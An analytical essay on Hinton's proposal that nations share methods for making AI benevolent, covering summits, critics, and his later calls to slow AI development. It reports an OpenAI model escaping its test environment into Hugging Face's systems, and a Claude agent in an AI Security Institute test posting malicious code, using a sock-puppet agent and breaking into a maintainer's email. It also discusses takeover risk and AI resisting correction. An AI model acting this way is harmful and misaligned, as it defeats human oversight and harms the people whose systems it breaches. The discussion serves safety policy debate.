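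*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore that included researchers from both the United States and China. It divides AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The second area includes specifying what an AI should do and training it to do that, so alignment is among the priorities. The document shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on what to study, but that is easier than deciding what to share, and it does not bind any government to exchange results.

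### What have governments done?

Countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, a year after Li Qiang proposed it and the day before that year's conference opened, according to *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, CGTN. CGTN presents the organization as a response to the wishes of the Global South, and the guests it quotes talk about training students and helping countries build AI skills.

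The action plan that China released with the proposal, which Geopolitechs published in English, calls for sharing information about threats, recognising one another's safety tests and investing in research to make AI safer and easier to interpret. It does not set up an exchange of alignment methods or separate safety from capability as Hinton does. It also calls for countries to share open-source software, datasets and computing infrastructure, and Li offered to share Chinese technology. Hinton assumes that countries will guard whatever makes AI smart, but China sees some advantage in spreading it. An American government that wants to stay ahead may therefore suspect that a Chinese-led body would spread capabilities along with safety.

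The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, looks more like what Hinton has in mind. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. Members tried testing AI models jointly, using software that the British and Singaporean governments had helped develop. The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluating models as one of the harder areas for cooperation, and the countries that cooperated here were friendly. In Hinton's network, countries would also share ways to change how a model behaves.

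The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to a new dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

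None of these arrangements is known to include sharing alignment methods. The incident channel comes closest, since a report of how a model escaped control might help the other country prevent the same failure. The reported agreement on military decisions fits Hinton's rule poorly, because it concerns weapons, where he expected no cooperation.

Companies and universities already publish some alignment methods, such as RLHF and inoculation prompting. Chinese researchers became Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers in 2017 and still were when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, although most American safety papers had no foreign authors.

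Publication requires no negotiation, but companies choose what to publish, and they may leave out the details that make a method work on their best models. Hinton's institutes would add most by testing published methods on each country's strongest models, including unreleased ones, and reporting the failures. A report that a popular method stops working above a certain level of capability could greatly help a rival's safety researchers without showing anyone how to reach that level.

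### Starting without the United States

Hinton doubts that the United States will take part soon. RT reported that he said in Shanghai that "rational" nations should find it fairly easy to cooperate, but that it might be "difficult" for the United States under its current administration. He told Zhao that he didn't expect collaboration while Trump was in power because Trump was determined to dominate AI completely. He thought China's leaders were far more likely to understand the threat, since many of them are engineers.

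He suggested that some European countries, Singapore and South Korea could begin, perhaps with China as a very important partner, and that the United States could join later. The new dialogue suggests that he was too pessimistic about American willingness to talk, but it doesn't yet contradict his doubts about joint research.

Starting without the United States would leave a large gap, because American companies make the most capable models. The other countries would test methods on weaker models, which might not show where those methods fail. They could still learn something useful, and Hinton says any collaboration is much better than none.

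Hinton's reasoning implies that the group should also give its results to the United States without waiting for it to join. A takeover by an American AI would harm Europeans and Chinese as much as a takeover by a European or Chinese AI. If the spillover were small, the group would gain from sharing a method that worked even if the United States shared nothing in return.

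## How have others responded, and has Hinton's position changed?

The best-known responses to Hinton take up his call for cooperation or his warnings about AI, and leave the separability claim alone.

### Scientists and officials in China

Just before the Shanghai conference, Hinton attended the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists and policy experts from China and the West. The meeting ran in the same city from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended with a joint statement, in which the signatories warned that some AI systems already have both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who like Hinton have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, as well as an Anthropic researcher and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

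The signatories asked for three things, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Developers should have to show that their models are safe, by testing and monitoring them before and after release. Countries should agree on red lines AI must never cross, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. And researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that nobody has to add safety later.

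This supports Hinton's call for cooperation, but none of the three requests depends on the separability claim. The request for safety by design even fits poorly with that claim. A safety method is easiest to share if laboratories can apply it to models they already have, but a laboratory that builds safety into a system from the start may be unable to explain how it made the system safe without explaining the system itself.

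An earlier IDAIS statement is closer to the sharing proposal. In Venice in September 2024, Hinton and other scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and suggested that states set it apart as an area for academic and technical cooperation. So he had backed the political part of his proposal, cooperation between states, ten months before Shanghai, where he added a technical reason for thinking that sharing would be safe.

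Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, met Hinton and other experts on 24 July, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to the official account of that meeting, quoted in Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he said that AI "must remain under human control", but in his talks he doubted that it could. The official wording is closer to Premier Li Qiang's opening speech, in which Li said that humanity should always control AI.

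Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, thinks Hinton probably raised the risk of losing control of AI in these meetings, but the official accounts don't specify which risks he discussed. The meetings are therefore weak evidence that the officials accept his reasoning.

Pandaily reported that Hinton received a standing ovation when he joined a panel. His tiger comparison spread quickly on Chinese social media, helped by an idiom about raising a tiger and inviting trouble. At the same conference, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for the United States and China to cooperate on keeping self-improving AI under control. Schmidt's remarks support Hinton's politics but have no bearing on whether making AI benevolent is separable from making it smart.

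Zhou Bowen, who shared a stage with Hinton, has proposed a "45-degree law", which says that safety and capability should advance in proportion, like a 45-degree line on a graph. He first presented it in 2024, so it is not a reply to Hinton. Plotting safety against capability assumes that researchers can measure them separately, which supports Hinton's claim. But Zhou also told the 2025 conference that AI able to outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields should be able to reflect on itself, to ensure that it stays safe. If safety at that level depends on this ability, a country that shared its method for making AI safe might also be sharing some capability.

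### Unconfirmed endorsements

The British and Canadian science ministers and Barack Obama support Hinton's idea, according to Stellar Moments' summary of his Hobart lecture. These endorsements are unverified. The summary doesn't name the ministers, quote any of the three or mention where they expressed support. It is also unclear whether they are supposed to support the network of institutes or the separability claim, which appears in the summary's previous sentence. The City of Hobart offered a live stream of the lecture, and a recording could settle what Hinton said, but it would still be only his account of their views.

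### LeCun, Li and Sutton

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded on LinkedIn that Hinton's call for AI with maternal instincts was a simplified version of objective-driven AI, an approach LeCun had advocated for years, The Decoder reported. Developers would design the architecture so that a system could act only to achieve the objectives they gave it, and only within fixed guardrails. Some guardrails would be broad, such as empathy and subservience to humans, but many would be simple rules, such as not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun expects these built-in objectives to serve the same role in AI as instincts do in animals.

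LeCun and Hinton agree that AI needs something like an instinct to protect people. They disagree about subservience. Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that trying to keep AI permanently subservient would fail. LeCun looks to the architecture for this instinct, while Hinton looks mostly to training.

LeCun's approach has consequences for what countries should share, though he was not discussing that question. Anyone could publish a list of guardrails, but the architecture makes a system obey them, and a country might want to keep the architecture secret if it also made AI better at planning. Obeying the guardrails also requires capability, because a robot can't keep its knife away from people unless it can recognise them and predict where its arm will go.

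The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects to Hinton's emphasis on extinction. In 2025 she told Margaret Hoover, presenter of the American television programme *Firing Line*, that AI poses urgent risks, but that talk of extinction is overblown and a poor basis for policy. Hoover put this to Hinton in an interview that the Chinese news site Guancha translated in November 2026 under the headline *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* ("China's understanding of AI is much deeper than the US government's"). He answered by contrasting experts who gave up jobs at AI companies to warn the public with company owners who want no regulation and insist that there is no risk. This does not answer Li's objection, because she accepts that there are serious risks and disagrees about which of them should guide policy. Her remarks concern Hinton's wider view of AI risk, not separability or the comparison with a mother and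 baby, although Hoover set Li's ideal of "human-centred" AI beside that comparison.

Hoover also brought up Pope Leo XIV's claim in an encyclical that AI systems feel nothing and cannot develop a moral conscience. If the Pope is right, an AI could never love people as a mother loves her child, but it might still reliably act to protect them. That would be enough for the more modest kind of benevolence Hinton sometimes describes.

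Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and another Turing Award winner, spoke in Shanghai seven weeks after Hinton. He said that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that some of the people and organisations encouraging that fear benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Like Hinton, he expects AI to surpass human intelligence and power to flow to the most intelligent agents. Hinton treats this as the danger, while Sutton wants people to embrace it with courage and "a sense of adventure". They disagree largely about whether it would be bad for people to lose control, and no experiment on training methods could settle that question.

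Sutton also doubts that the world will reach a consensus, and he prefers "decentralized cooperation" to a common purpose. This bears on Hinton's call for cooperation less than it might seem, because Hinton's network of national institutes is itself fairly decentralised and its members would need to share only one purpose.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton more bluntly in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Huang is right that the number has no scientific basis, as Hinton admits, but the bus comparison would still hold if the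 chance were 2 percent.

None of these critics argues that sharing a method for making AI benevolent would help a rival make AI smarter. The alignment research closest to that question includes Christiano's defence of RLHF and Ren and colleagues' comparison of safety and capability scores, but both appeared before Hinton made his claim.

### From sharing to slowing down

In July 2025 Hinton told One Decision that he saw no chance of stopping AI development, but by September 2026 he was calling for developers to slow it down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI's capabilities had outrun people's ability to understand and control it. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that the warning was sensible, and that it would be foolish to build AI smarter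 than people before anyone knew how to keep it under control. Hinton addressed a briefing for American senators on 16 September.

Hinton's advice in September goes further than his proposal in Shanghai, which would have let countries share safety methods while still competing to build smarter AI. A government that followed the September advice would have to stop short of superintelligence until researchers had worked out how to make AI benevolent.

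Hinton held both positions at once. He joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence in October 2025, and he still defended separability in the interview with Zhao published that December. The proposals also complement each other. Slowing down gives researchers time to find a method for making AI benevolent, sharing spreads that method, and a rival that had accepted a limit on capability could do less with any spillover.

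Amodei and Hinton differ on where to begin. Amodei wants leading companies in democratic countries to agree on safety benchmarks and limits on the pace of progress, and he leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to the last of his three steps. Hinton would like China in the group early, perhaps before the United States.

Hinton has also become more insistent about regulation. He told Hoover that ordinary people should demand it, and he called it absurd to let AI companies regulate themselves. Regulation would fill a gap in the sharing proposal, because an institute can publish a method for making AI benevolent but can't make a company use it.

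On 13 October 2026, Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter calling for an international body to standardise how developers contain AI during testing and to record containment failures (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Developers would have to report every security incident in which an AI escaped, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter followed several such incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

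A containment standard changes the computers around a model without making the model benevolent, and Hinton expects AI much smarter than people to escape any controls people devise. The new body would therefore mainly help with the systems that come before superintelligence. It might still be easier to agree on than his network of institutes, because a better-sealed test environment does little to make the model inside it smarter, so rivals could share the design with less fear of helping each other build more capable AI. However, a detailed report of an escape might teach a rival how to break into other systems.

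### Would benevolence survive self-modification?

At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, Hinton questioned whether developers could make AI protective of people in a way that would last once it could change its own code. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports this, citing the Spanish news agency EFE. He had sounded more confident in Las Vegas the year before, when he expected such an AI to keep caring about people.

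A good argument supports his earlier view. An AI that cared about people would judge any change to itself by how the change would affect them. It would reject a change that made it care less, because it would expect to protect them less afterward. Bostrom made the general point in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to preserve its present goals, because its future self will then keep pursuing them.

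The same reasoning would lead a malicious AI to preserve its malice, so developers would have to get the disposition right before the AI could resist correction. The argument also covers only deliberate changes. A caring AI might accidentally weaken its concern for people while rewriting itself to become a better programmer, much as Betley and colleagues' coding exercises changed GPT-4o's character. A cautious AI could examine each new version of itself before switching to it, but it would need a reliable test of a smarter system's goals, which Hinton's institutes also lack.

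Self-modification is a problem for the sharing proposal because institutes can test a method only on the models they have. Suppose a Korean institute confirms that a French method works on a Korean model, which then helps design its successor. The result would be weak evidence about the successor and weaker evidence about the model after that. The partners would have to repeat their tests for each generation or find a method that each generation passed on to the next.

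It also makes separability harder to maintain, because an AI that makes itself smarter by changing its own design could alter its benevolence with each gain in capability. This may happen soon. Hinton told Hoover that AI already writes almost all of Anthropic's code and has made research there much faster.

Hinton raised this as an open question and kept the goal of making AI benevolent. "So we should make them so they really care about us," he told *The Telegraph* at the festival.

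### The Hinton Lectures

Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, with Hinton as host. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would still be very high if they did.

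According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton told the audience that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things. That is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which doesn't settle whether making AI benevolent is separable from making it smart.

Both men described RLHF as a stopgap, because a model can give answers that people like regardless of its aims. Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, the agent set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue for the code. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

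Hinton still wants AI that cares about people as a mother does. He told Hoover he thought such an AI could be trained, but researchers had hardly studied how. So his institutes would first have to find a method worth sharing, and they would have to find it quickly if Christiano is right about the next three years.
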